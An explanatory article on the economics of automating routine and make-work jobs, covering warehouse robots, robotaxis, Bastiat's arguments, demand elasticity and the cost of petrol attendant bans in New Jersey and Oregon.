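# Automating low-value manual and make-work jobs: the case for, the case against, and why places get stuck protecting jobs

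## What does it mean to automate low-value or make-work labour?

Automation means that a machine or program does work that a person did before. People have argued about its effect on workers since the Industrial Revolution. The economist David Ricardo conceded in 1821 that machinery could hurt the labouring class, and John Maynard Keynes raised a similar worry in 1930. Part of today's argument concerns routine physical and service work, such as cleaning, carrying, driving, picking goods off shelves and working at a till. Machines already do some of this work, and governments, unions and voters can let them do more, slow their spread, or forbid them.

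People in this debate lump together two quite different sorts of job. A hospital cleaner earns little, but the hospital could not run without the cleaning. A petrol pump attendant whose job exists because a law requires it may earn about the same, yet many drivers would happily fill the tank themselves. The reasons for and against automation differ between the two.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation start from the task, meaning one piece of a job that a person or a machine can do, and treat a job as a bundle of tasks. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) sets out this approach, in which each task goes either to labour or to capital. When machines improve or get cheaper, some tasks move from labour to capital and firms reorganise the rest.

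Automation has changed what a warehouse picker does without eliminating the job. Without robots, a picker filling an order has to walk to the shelf, find the item, reach in, work out how to hold it, pull it out and put it in a box. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, a company whose low robots slide under a whole shelf and carry it to the worker. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes how the robots took over the walking while people still decided how to pick up a book or a bottle of shampoo. The trade site btw.media lists machines that later took over other tasks: Proteus moves wheeled carts, Robin lifts packages off a pile, Cardinal sorts heavy parcels and Vulcan reaches into crowded fabric shelves.

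Why does a firm automate part of a job and then stop? Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a simple version of the calculation. Let *w* be what a person costs per task and *c* what the machine costs, so that each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and a sensible firm starts with the easy ones. If the firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, fitting the machine to the next one costs an extra *k*α, where *k* measures how awkward the work is. Setting aside the effect on customers' spending, which is the paper's main subject, the firm carries on until the extra cost eats up the saving:

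*k*α = *s*, so α = *s*/*k*.

With a saving of 8 and a *k* of 16, the firm automates half the tasks. If the machine gets cheaper, the firm automates more of them. If the work is uniform enough that *k* is 8 or less, the firm automates the whole job.

How automation changes the demand for workers depends on three effects. Suppose a parcel needs ten minutes of human work and a machine takes over four of them.

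- The **displacement effect** is the direct loss. A hundred parcels used to need 1,000 minutes of labour and now need 600.
- The **productivity effect** pulls the other way. Parcels get cheaper to send, people order more of them, and the firm needs hands for the remaining six minutes of each. Orders would have to rise by two thirds to bring this firm's labour back to where it was, which is a lot to ask. But buyers who pay less for parcels also have money left for other things, and somebody has to make those.
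- The **new-task effect**, which the literature calls reinstatement, comes from kinds of work that did not exist before. *AI and jobs* gives app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as examples.

Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises two of the best-known findings, which point in different directions. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. David Autor and colleagues, using eight decades of job titles and census records, found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The two results are compatible because the robot estimate covers factory machines over a couple of decades, and new occupations can take much longer to build up.

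The new tasks and productivity gains that offset displacement need not build up at a steady rate. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) broke down the growth of American labour demand and found that over the previous three decades displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while the new-task effect had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. New work did eventually appear in the long historical record, which is a reason for some confidence but no guarantee that it will happen again.

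### Three meanings of "low-value"

People who call a job low-value may mean that it pays badly, that the worker adds little to output, or that buyers do not want it done at all.

Cleaning is the standard example of badly paid work. Its pay is low largely because many people can do it and need the money, so the wage is a poor measure of how much everyone else would lose if nobody did it. Useful work, such as handling parcels in a warehouse, can also be so unpleasant that employers struggle to keep staff. According to Fortune (2025), some teams at Amazon warned that the company might run out of people to hire because its warehouse workers quit or lost their jobs so quickly.

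Whether a worker "adds little to output" depends on the alternative. Warehouse picking is becoming low-value in this sense. The work still has to be done, but once a machine can do it at a similar cost, a human picker contributes only the difference between the two. Automation could save Amazon about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers, according to internal documents that the New York Times saw and Fortune (2025) reported on. That is a small saving per item but a very large one over billions of items. The same picker doing the same work added a great deal in 2010, when no machine could do the job.

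Make-work is work done mainly so that someone has a job. Buyers would refuse to pay for it if they had the choice. The classic example is a lift attendant in a building with push-button lifts, provided that a rule or contract keeps the attendant there. Featherbedding is a closely related term for a rule or contract that makes an employer keep more workers than the work needs.

A buyer's refusal to pay for a job is a useful test of whether it is make-work. A lift attendant in a grand hotel is not doing make-work if the hotel employs them because guests like the service. But the test can mislead when a worker protects people who are not paying. Passengers on a freight-carrying ferry might not pay extra for a second crew member, even though people in other boats would be glad of one. Economists call an effect on people other than the one who decides an externality. A job that a rule requires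 for a real safety gain is therefore not make-work, even if every customer objects to it, though the two sides often dispute whether the gain is real.

Low pay and make-work don't always go together. A docker under a generous staffing agreement, for example, can be very well paid for hours when there is nothing to do.

### A worked example

A worker earns 20 an hour and could earn 15 elsewhere if the job ended. A machine would do the same work for 12 an hour.

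If the firm brings in the machine, it saves 20 − 12 = 8. The worker drops from 20 to 15 and loses 5, so society gains 8 − 5 = 3 overall.

The 15 is the **opportunity cost of labour**, the value of what the worker would do if the job ended, including other work and free time. The 5 is the **worker's rent**, the part of the wage above that opportunity cost, which the worker would lose with the job.

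The wage cancels out of the total gain to society. If *b* is the opportunity cost of the labour, the firm gains *w* − *c* and the worker loses *w* − *b*, so the total gain is *b* − *c*, which is 15 − 12 = 3. The machine frees an hour of labour worth 15 elsewhere and uses 12 worth of resources. But the firm compares the machine's cost with the wage, so its choice can differ from what is best for society. If the machine cost 17 instead of 12, the firm would still save 3 and the worker would still lose 5, leaving society worse off by 2.

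Optimists and pessimists about automation can accept the same arithmetic, and much of their disagreement is over the value of *b*. Setting *b* at 15 assumes that another job is waiting. For a 58-year-old worker in a town with one large employer, *b* might be 4, the value of some extra free time, and then even the cheap machine produces a loss of 8.

The sum also treats a unit of money as equal whoever holds it. Someone who cares more about 5 lost by a picker than about 8 gained by shareholders would give the picker's loss more weight. The firm may not keep all of its 8 for long, since competition tends to turn part of the saving into lower prices.

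### Rules that keep jobs, and the trap

A job-preservation rule is any law, contract or tax meant to keep people in jobs that a machine could do. Each type changes the worked example differently.

A ban, such as a law against self-service petrol, stops the firm from using the machine, so the firm goes on paying 20. A staffing requirement allows the machine but insists on a person beside it, so the firm would pay both 12 and 20 and will usually not automate. Four Minneapolis councillors proposed a rule of this type in September 2026, which would require a licensed driver in every self-driving car (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). Its sponsors cite safety as well as jobs, so its purpose is mixed. A union contract can contain either kind of restriction. Unlike a law, it needs the employer's signature, which the employer normally gives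 in return for something.

An automation tax, a charge on machines that replace labour, raises the cost of a machine but leaves the decision with the firm. In the example, any tax above 8 stops the firm from buying the machine that costs 12. With a tax of exactly 5, the size of the worker's rent, the firm still buys that machine but no longer buys the one that costs 17, and both decisions match the social sum.

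Delay is the least visible form. Officials put off issuing a licence or drop a proposal, as New York's governor Kathy Hochul did in February 2026 when she withdrew a plan to let automated vehicles expand beyond New York City. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, delaying the machine that costs 12 preserves 10,000 of the worker's income and costs society a net 6,000.

The firm could install the cheap machine and pay the worker 6 an hour for as long as the old job would have lasted. The worker would then have 15 + 6 = 21 instead of 20, and the firm would pay 12 + 6 = 18 instead of 20. Any payment between 5 and 8 leaves both better off. If the town, the union or the firm keeps the old job anyway, it is in what can be called a **job-preservation trap**, in which decision-makers keep a job although another arrangement, with compensation, would leave everyone concerned better off.

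The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use "trap" for nearly the opposite, a situation in which competing firms automate more than is good for them. The words "with compensation" matter because a worker who expects to lose 5 and receive nothing has good reason to oppose the machine, and is trapped only by the lack of an offer. Where the machine costs 17, the firm's saving of 3 cannot cover the worker's loss of 5, so no deal is possible and protecting the job is not a trap.

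### What machines do in late 2026

Warehouses are furthest along with automation. Amazon has more than a million robots alongside over 1.5 million full- and part-time workers, according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026). Scott Dresser, Amazon's vice-president for robotics, told Ars Technica in October that most of the robots move things around and, as 虎嗅网 reports, only a few thousand are arms that can grasp an item or a package. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026.

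Grasping is still hard for robots. Between January and March 2025 the Vulcan arm attempted 5,157 picks from real shelves and completed 4,690, or 90.9 percent. It also passed about 19 percent of requests to people before trying, because its software could not find a workable plan. Overall, the robot completed about 73 of every 100 picks requested, and a failed pick can send the whole shelf on an extra trip. These figures are more than a year old, and the arm has probably improved.

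Announcements are a poor guide to which robots warehouses use. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. By February 2026, a note on the same company page, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), stated that Amazon no longer used the system in operations. Amazon's plans are more ambitious. Documents that the New York Times saw in 2025 projected that the company would avoid more than 160,000 hires in the United States by 2027, a figure that does not count dismissals.

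Automation can also change the job for the workers who remain, which a headcount does not measure. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University whom Wilkins quotes, points out that older automation mostly happened away from people, while these robots work close to them and can set the pace.

Robotaxis have moved from trial to ordinary service in some American cities. Rogelberg reports that Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in September 2026, up from 700 in early 2025. Its public service reached 14 cities that month (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, around 51,000 a day, and nearly half the miles had no passenger in the car (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are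 Piling Up*). Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). But self-driving cars made up less than 1 percent of the American ride-hailing market in 2025, and Goldman Sachs expects about 8 percent by 2030.

Humanoid robots have arms and usually legs so that they can work in places laid out for people. Their first commercial jobs were narrow. In June 2024, the logistics company GXO announced that it would use Agility Robotics' Digit to carry plastic totes in a Georgia warehouse. That August, BMW reported that a humanoid from the start-up Figure had placed sheet-metal parts into fixtures in a South Carolina trial. Each robot did one repetitive task out of the many that a warehouse hand or a car worker does.

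Self-checkout is the machine that most people have used, and it is only partly automated. The till adds up the bill and takes the money, but the customer does the scanning and bagging, unpaid, that a cashier used to do. It also makes theft easier. In 2024 the American discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from thousands of its shops, largely because of theft, and put employees back on the tills.

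## Why do most economists favour automating this work?

Most economists think that automating routine work makes a country richer, and few think it has destroyed jobs overall. When the University of Chicago's business school polled leading academic economists, more than three quarters agreed that automation had not reduced employment in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists*. But a third agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated.

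### Where the saved money goes

Frédéric Bastiat, a French journalist who campaigned for free trade, gave the classic version of the argument in his 1850 pamphlet *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. His character James Goodfellow pays two workers a franc each, then rigs up ropes and weights that halve the work and dismisses one of the workers.

1. One worker now produces what two produced before, so the other is free to do something else.
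2. Somebody has a spare franc. At first it is Goodfellow. Once his competitors copy the ropes, they undercut each other until the price falls by a franc, and then his customers have it.
3. Whoever has the franc spends it on something new.
4. That spending pays for other work, and the dismissed worker moves to it. The country has everything it had before, plus whatever the second worker now makes.

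Bastiat argued that when a machine replaces a worker, onlookers notice the dismissal but overlook the franc the employer saves in wages. His argument doesn't depend on people buying more of the cheaper product. If every man already owns a hat and a machine halves the price, hat sales may not rise, but buyers then spend the money they save on something else, such as food or furniture.

Steps 1 to 3 are close to arithmetic, but step 4 is a prediction. Bastiat went too far when he wrote that a machine which frees workers "necessarily makes available at the same time the money that pays them". The money may go to another town, to imported goods or to people with different skills. Displaced workers can't always move into the new jobs, and they often lose earnings for years. The steps also depend on firms automating about the right amount, and some economists dispute that they do.

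The argument is stronger for make-work than for useful work. In the last section's example, a machine costing 12 an hour freed labour worth 15 elsewhere, so society gained 3. The machine was needed because people still wanted the work done. If a rule keeps an attendant in a push-button lift, nothing has to replace the attendant, so society gains roughly the whole 15. Even if the attendant's labour were worth only 4 elsewhere, society would still gain 4, whereas replacing a useful worker in that position would cost society 8. The attendant loses as much income as the useful worker would.

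### Candles, and the lump of labour

In Bastiat's *The Petition of the Manufacturers of Candles* (1845), the candlemakers of France ask the Chamber of Deputies to protect them from the sun, which they call a ruinous foreign competitor. They want a law requiring people to close all windows, shutters and skylights. They argue that people would then need more tallow and oil, so farmers would raise more cattle and thousands of ships would go whaling. Each step is plausible, but the French would be poorer because they would be paying for light they used to get free.

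Bastiat was arguing against tariffs. The deputies kept out foreign iron and cloth because these goods were cheap, and by that reasoning they should also have kept out daylight, which costs nothing. Five years later he applied the same logic to machines, arguing that a bargain is equally good whether a foreigner or a machine supplies it.

Bastiat's candlemakers' petition, which asks for a law to block out sunlight, shows that creating work is never a sufficient reason for a rule, since any obstacle creates work for the people who have to get round it. This is a strong argument against make-work, but it doesn't prove that cheaper alternatives harm nobody when they arrive. The sun was there before the candle trade, so no candlemaker lost a living to its arrival, but workers do lose their livings to new machines. People who want compensation or more time for those workers are not asking for a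 ban on the machines.

Economists also accuse opponents of automation of the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* traces the mocking name to an 1891 article on piece work by David Schloss. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) gives the standard refutation. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, yet total employment grew enormously. Workers spend what they earn, and their spending pays for other people's work.

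So a machine that takes over a hundred jobs does not leave the country permanently a hundred jobs short, but the same hundred people may not get the new jobs, or like them. The St. Louis Fed's article acknowledges that some farmers who moved to factory work probably found it less satisfying and less rewarding, and that specialised workers who lose their jobs may drop out of the labour force. People can also oppose a machine without believing that the amount of work is fixed, for instance because they expect the new jobs to be worse. Tom Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, complains that economists routinely invoke the lump-of-labour fallacy to dismiss proposals to share out working hours.

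The farm example also depends on people being better than machines at the new work. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists thought that rapid progress could lead large numbers of people to leave the workforce. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the median forecast for a scenario in which AI does better than people at most mental and physical tasks. In that forecast, the share of American adults in the labour force falls from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and AI accounts for roughly half of the drop, or some 10 million workers.

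### When automation adds jobs in the same trade

Sometimes displaced workers can stay in their trade because it grows. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out when this happens. Let *A* be output per worker and *w* the wage. If firms compete and labour is the main cost, the price is *p* = *w*/*A*. Buyers order an amount *D*(*p*), so the trade needs *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A* workers.

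Now suppose productivity rises by a small share *g*. The price falls by about the same share. How much more people buy depends on the **price elasticity of demand**, *e*, which is the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. Orders therefore rise by about *e* × *g*, but each order needs about *g* less labour. The change in employment is roughly

*e* × *g* − *g* = (*e* − 1) × *g*.

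If 100 workers at a depot each handle 10 parcels an hour, the depot handles 1,000 an hour. A 10 percent rise in productivity raises each worker's output to 11 parcels an hour.

- If *e* is 1.5, orders rise by 15 percent to 1,150, and the depot needs about five more workers. The formula gives (1.5 − 1) × 10% = +5%.
- If *e* is 0.5, orders rise by only 5 percent to 1,050, and the depot needs about five fewer. The formula gives (0.5 − 1) × 10% = −5%.

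The break-even point is *e* = 1, but only if the price falls as fast as productivity rises. If wages are half of the firm's costs, the price falls half as far, and *e* must be above 2 before the trade adds jobs.

Bessen, an economist at Boston University, used the formula to explain why the American textile, steel and car industries each added workers for decades as they automated, then shed workers as automation continued. By his rough estimates, elasticity fell steeply in all three industries.

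| Industry | Early elasticity | Later elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

By these figures, a 10 percent productivity gain would have added about 11 percent to the cotton workforce in 1810 and cut it by nearly 10 percent in 1995. Bessen argues that this is because people buy cloth for its most valuable uses first. When cloth is expensive, a family has few clothes and buys more as the price falls. Once it has enough clothes and curtains, a lower price hardly changes how much it buys. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption a hundredfold, which implies more than three times as much labour. But American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

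Imports explain some of that fall, and Bessen's model doesn't capture that part. Actual employment drops below his predictions for steel after 1982 and for textiles after 1995. He also had to assume a particular distribution for how much buyers value cloth or steel. His curves fit the history very closely, but series that move in one direction for a century are easy to fit. The broad pattern of growth and then decline is better established than any single number in the table.

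The formula holds only while people still do part of the job, an important limit for driving and warehouse work. Bessen checked the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found just one, lift operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. In almost all the others, machines had taken over only some of the tasks. Even so, he thought in 2019 that AI might soon take over some drivers' and warehouse workers' jobs completely. If cheap robotaxi rides doubled the number of trips, they would add work for cleaners and mechanics but none for drivers. At supermarket tills, the problem is more likely to be a low *e*, since few people eat more because the checkout is cheaper to run.

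### Injuries

Automation could raise output and, if robots do the lifting and welding, should also reduce injuries. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, tested this with injury records that about 80,000 American employers a year filed with the federal safety regulator between 2005 and 2011.

The researchers had robot numbers by industry but not by place, so they estimated each local labour market's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990. An area full of car plants counted as highly exposed because car makers were buying many robots. Because something else, such as a local boom, could affect both robots and injuries, they based their main estimates on robot adoption in nine European countries, which should reflect improving technology and not local conditions in the US.

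Areas with 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, a reduction of 16 percent. In manufacturing the reduction was 1.75 injuries, or 28 percent, and there was no significant change in sectors with few industrial robots. Because these are rates per worker, a smaller workforce alone would not explain the reduction. The later arrival of robots also did not predict injury trends in 1996–2001, which makes it less likely that the areas with more robots were already getting safer.

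Robot numbers grew by only 0.37 per 1,000 workers over those years, so the actual improvement was smaller than the headline number, at about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. The researchers found no significant effect on injuries bad enough to keep people off work. In the same areas, deaths from drug and alcohol abuse rose by about 10 percent for each additional 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, which they attribute to pressure and fear in the job market. They found no such harm to mental health in Germany, where robots had not caused large job losses.

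Research on China also links automation to safer work. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025) reports that cities whose industries took on more robots between 2013 and 2019 had fewer serious accidents and deaths, and that injuries fell most among older and less educated workers. The researchers attribute about 70 percent of the decline to robots, which is a large share for one cause over six years.

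Warehouse robots have a more mixed safety record. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones, nearly the reverse of the factory result. The likely reason is that warehouse robots bring shelves to workers, who then have to pick faster. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) adds that some workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses reported targets two to three times higher than in its older warehouses, though they also called the work less exhausting. Managers set those targets, so a firm could keep the robots and lower the pace, though it would save less.

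### Could the winners pay the losers?

Economists usually use the **compensation test**, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, to judge whether a change is good when some people lose by it. A change passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. In the earlier example, the machine costing 12 passes and the one costing 17 fails.

Many economists think the gains from automation as a whole would be large enough to compensate the losers. American economists tended to agree with this in the Kent Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* poll, as did Australian economists in the Economic Society of Australia's *National Economic Panel*. A majority of the European panel that Chicago Booth polled also agreed.

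The test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, so a firm that saves 8 and pays the worker nothing passes just as well as one that pays the worker 6. The losers usually bear most of the loss themselves, and the American economists doubted that politicians would arrange the payments. It is hard to see who else would, because once competition has turned the saving into cheaper parcels, the gain is spread over millions of shoppers.

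Defenders of the test answer that the picker is also a shopper, who gains from hundreds of machines in other trades while losing from one. That may well be true for most people over a lifetime, but it is much less convincing for someone who loses a quarter of their pay at 58.

### Five popular arguments for automation

Engineers and managers often defend automation with simpler arguments than these. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) tries to refute five of them. Laurel Riek, a roboticist, and Lilly Irani, a social scientist, both at the University of California, San Diego, describe their paper as a motivated review from a pro-labour standpoint, so it is fair to check their rebuttals as closely as the arguments.

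**One argument is that nobody wants these jobs.** Riek and Irani accept that robots should clear mines and toxic waste, but they object when it comes to "dull" and "dirty" work, which they say is often bad because of low pay, poor equipment and bosses who control the pace. At one Japanese care home, staff put a patient-lifting robot in the closet within days, partly because they valued caring with their own hands. Roboticists have rarely examined these jobs closely. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 919 robotics papers that used the phrase. They found that 2.7 percent defined any of the terms and 8.7 percent named an actual job, most commonly pilot, soldier or farmer.

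Economic theory supports Riek and Irani here. People take unpleasant jobs because these beat their alternatives, so removing the jobs does not by itself help them. But some of these jobs are unpopular, as the rapid turnover in Amazon's warehouses suggests, and in those cases the workers' loss may be small.

One argument for automation is that there is a labour shortage. Riek and Irani reply that shortages usually have causes such as low pay, burnout or thin public budgets, which robots don't fix. This is a good answer for a single trade, since hospitals that pay more can usually hire more. It works less well for a whole country with an ageing population, because a nurse who moves for higher pay leaves a vacancy somewhere else. Machines can also relieve a shortage without fixing its cause. Riek and Irani are more persuasive when they argue that employers use the word "shortage" to avoid negotiating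 with workers.

Riek and Irani doubt the claim that AI can augment people without replacing them. At the bank JP Morgan Chase and the fragrance company Symrise, employees worked alongside AI tools for about a year and unintentionally trained the tools to do key parts of their jobs. Bessen's census count suggests that replacing a whole occupation is rare, but his formula supports Riek and Irani's doubt better than their examples do. If *e*, the elasticity of demand, is 0.5, a tool that makes every worker 10 percent more productive cuts jobs, however helpful the workers find it.

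**Automation creates new jobs, though not always better ones.** David Autor's work on occupations since 1940 shows that new jobs do appear, but Riek and Irani rightly question whether they are better for the people who lose the old ones. In Tech Brew's *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs*, Autor said that new work goes mostly to the highly skilled, while the growing jobs open to people without a degree, in food service for example, pay poorly. Riek and Irani give another example of poor new work, in which people follow robots around, clearing jams and entering override codes. They also describe a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, where strong unions helped machinists keep control of how they used automated tools, and the work stayed skilled.

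**Automation can increase leisure.** People in rich countries do far fewer hours of paid work a year than their great-great-grandparents did. Higher productivity made that possible, but unions and governments also had to fight for shorter days, often against employers' resistance. However, Riek and Irani cite the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that household machines did not shorten American women's housework, because people came to expect cleaner clothes and more elaborate meals.

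## What does it cost to keep jobs by law? The case of petrol pump attendants

New Jersey is the only American state where drivers may not pump their own petrol. An attendant must do it, and a station that lets customers serve themselves risks a fine. Other states have dropped the same rule, so economists can compare prices with and without it and estimate what each protected job costs.

### How the bans came and went

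In the late 1940s Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and undercut his competitors. According to an economics professor in the state, writing in The Conversation, the competitors tried to intimidate him, and somebody shot at the station from a passing car. When that didn't work, they formed an alliance and proposed a ban on self-service, which took effect in 1949. Oregon followed in 1951, and the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling* gives safety and jobs as the reasons.

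By 1968, 23 US states had banned self-service petrol, according to *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000). Pumps then became safer, card readers let drivers pay without seeing a cashier, and by 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still had a ban.

From January 2018, Oregon let stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people offer self-service. In 2023 the legislature extended self-service to the whole state. This was only a partial repeal, though people often call it a full one. Outside the rural counties, at least half of a station's pumps must still have an attendant, and both kinds of pump must charge the same price, according to the fuel sellers' guide *Promoting Affordable Fuels* (WPMA). New Jersey still bans self-service. In July 2026 the radio host Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*,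 complained that the ban was keeping out Buc-ee's, a Texan chain of travel stops.

### What a ban adds to the price

The best estimate comes from the economist Melo's *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (2023), which studied Oregon's 2018 decision to let stations in small counties offer self-service while keeping the ban in larger ones. Melo used a method called difference-in-differences, which here compares how prices changed in the two groups of counties over the same period. Using daily prices from the app GasBuddy for 2016 to 2019, Melo estimated that allowing self-service lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon. At the average American driver's 656 gallons a year, a household with three drivers would save about $90 a year.

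The method works only if prices in both groups of counties would otherwise have moved together. That seems reasonable, since the price of crude oil affects them all, but any other change that affected prices only in rural Oregon around 2018 would distort the estimate.

Johnson and Romeo had reached a similar estimate with a different method. They predicted how much self-service New Jersey and Oregon would have had without their bans on it, and found that the bans raised retail margins, the difference between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges, by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. Adjusted for inflation from 2000 to 2018, that is roughly 4 to 7 cents, so Melo's estimate is at the low end of their range.

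The bans also changed the kind of station people built. Johnson and Romeo found that they slowed the spread of stations with convenience stores but did little to protect small stations, one of their supporters' stated aims. Vandegrift and Bisti (2001), in *The Economic Effects of New Jersey's Self-Serve Operations Ban*, sampled stations in one New Jersey county and found that the ban led to fewer pumps. An owner who must pay someone to work each pump gains less from adding one. For similar reasons, owners there favoured repair garages, which need a lot of labour, over shops.

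Oregon's 2023 law is a poor second experiment. The East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023) reported that the motorists' association AAA expected no fall in prices because stations may not charge less for self-service. *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants*, from West Virginia University's Knee Center, finds no clear change in Oregon's prices, though other price swings may have hidden one.

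There is little evidence of large job losses either. A grocery workers' union forecast losses when the law passed, according to Fortune (2023), and Trueherz (2024), in *How Many Oregonians Does It Take to Fill a Tank?*, interviewed an attendant who had moved to a night shift elsewhere after staffing cuts at a station near Portland. But the statewide count did not fall: it was 5,950 in May 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*), 6,080 a year later (WageDex, *Automotive and Watercraft Service Attendants in Oregon*) and about 6,270 in 2025 (America by Numbers). These counts also include people who change oil and tyres, so a modest drop in pump attendants might not show up in them.

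A large drop was unlikely because the law still requires attendants. Dacia Grayber, who chaired the committee that heard the bill, wanted to keep them. "We're not in the business of jobs destruction," she said, according to Reason's *Oregon Partially Repeals Ban on Adults Fueling Their Own Cars*. The magazine also reports that full service has basically disappeared in the 48 states without a ban.

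### The cost of each job in New Jersey

Drivers in New Jersey used 3.4 billion gallons of petrol on the road in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor-Fuel Use* (2025). The Knee Center puts the number of attendants at about 7,000. With Melo's 4.4 cents, the cost per job is

3,401,292,000 × $0.044 ÷ 7,000 ≈ $21,400 a year.

The figure of 7,000 is fairly accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 8,910 people in the wider occupation in New Jersey in 2023, where it was 3.48 times as common as nationally. At the national rate New Jersey would have had about 2,560, so the ban seems to support about 6,350 jobs.

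The $21,400 is less than an attendant earns, which is about $16 an hour or $33,360 for a full year. The ban would have to add 6.9 cents to the price of each gallon to cover the whole wage bill. Either stations with attendants save money somewhere else, or their owners absorb part of the cost, or the ban raises prices more in New Jersey than it did in rural Oregon. Melo expects a larger effect in New Jersey, where labour costs more, and warns against applying the Oregon figure directly to other countries. Sal Risalvato, who used to head the state's station owners' association, predicted savings of about 15 cents or more a gallon at the self-service pump. That is more than twice the 6.9 cents needed to cover wages, so it is hard to believe as an average.

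Even if drivers do pay $21,400 for each job, society loses less than that, because part of the money is a transfer from drivers to attendants. Only the worker's rent, the part of the wage above the least they would accept for the job, counts as a transfer.

That rent is probably small for most attendants, because stations have trouble hiring them. Trueherz reports that Oregon had 596 vacancies for attendants in 2022 and that employers called 93 percent of them difficult to fill. One attendant, Derris Parhm, earns the same as in a previous job at Subaru. Another, Jake Harris, had spent six years collecting cans for recycling and must have gained much more by becoming an attendant. If the average New Jersey attendant could earn $14 an hour elsewhere, the rent is about $4,200 a year.

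Drivers also benefit, since they can stay in the car. If a fill is 12 gallons, the ban costs them 53 cents each time. Suppose the average driver thinks the service is worth 25 cents. Over 283 million fills a year, the service would be worth $71 million to drivers, or $10,100 per job.

| Per job, per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra that drivers pay at the pump | $21,400 |
| Less the worker's rent | −$4,200 |
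| Less the value of the service to drivers | −$10,100 |
| True loss | $7,100 |

For 7,000 jobs, the true loss is about $50 million a year, a third of what drivers pay. The $14 and the 25 cents are both guesses, and the result depends more on the 25 cents, the value drivers place on the service per fill. The loss is $17,200 per job if they place no value on it and zero if they value it at 42 cents. If the ban adds 6.9 cents a gallon, the service would have to be worth about 72 cents a fill to justify it. The table also leaves out the shops and larger stations that nobody built because of the ban.

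People in New Jersey say they like being served. In a 2022 Rutgers poll cited by The Conversation, nearly three out of four opposed lifting the ban on self-service. In a Monmouth University poll the same year, a slight majority would have allowed self-service if every station had to keep offering full service too, but 60 percent preferred the ban if stations could drop full service. Respondents didn't have to pay the 53 cents when they answered, though, so the polls don't measure whether being served is worth 42 cents to them.

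The disappearance of full service elsewhere suggests that most drivers won't pay for it, though this evidence is biased toward understating demand. At the volumes above, a full-time attendant in New Jersey serves about 19 cars an hour. Where only a few customers want service, the attendant stands idle between them, so the station has to charge each one far more than 53 cents, and some people who would happily pay 53 cents go without.

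The value of the service also depends on the weather. An attendant in Portland told Trueherz that everybody wanted to pump their own petrol in a heatwave, and nobody did in heavy rain.

### The defence of the bans

A few economists have defended the bans. Scott (2007), in *Fill'er Up*, asked whether a ban could bring social and economic benefits without raising the price of petrol, and concluded that the bans in Oregon and New Jersey made good sense. The claim about prices now looks wrong, given what Melo found in Oregon. The other benefits could still justify paying a few cents more a gallon, as the break-even sums show.

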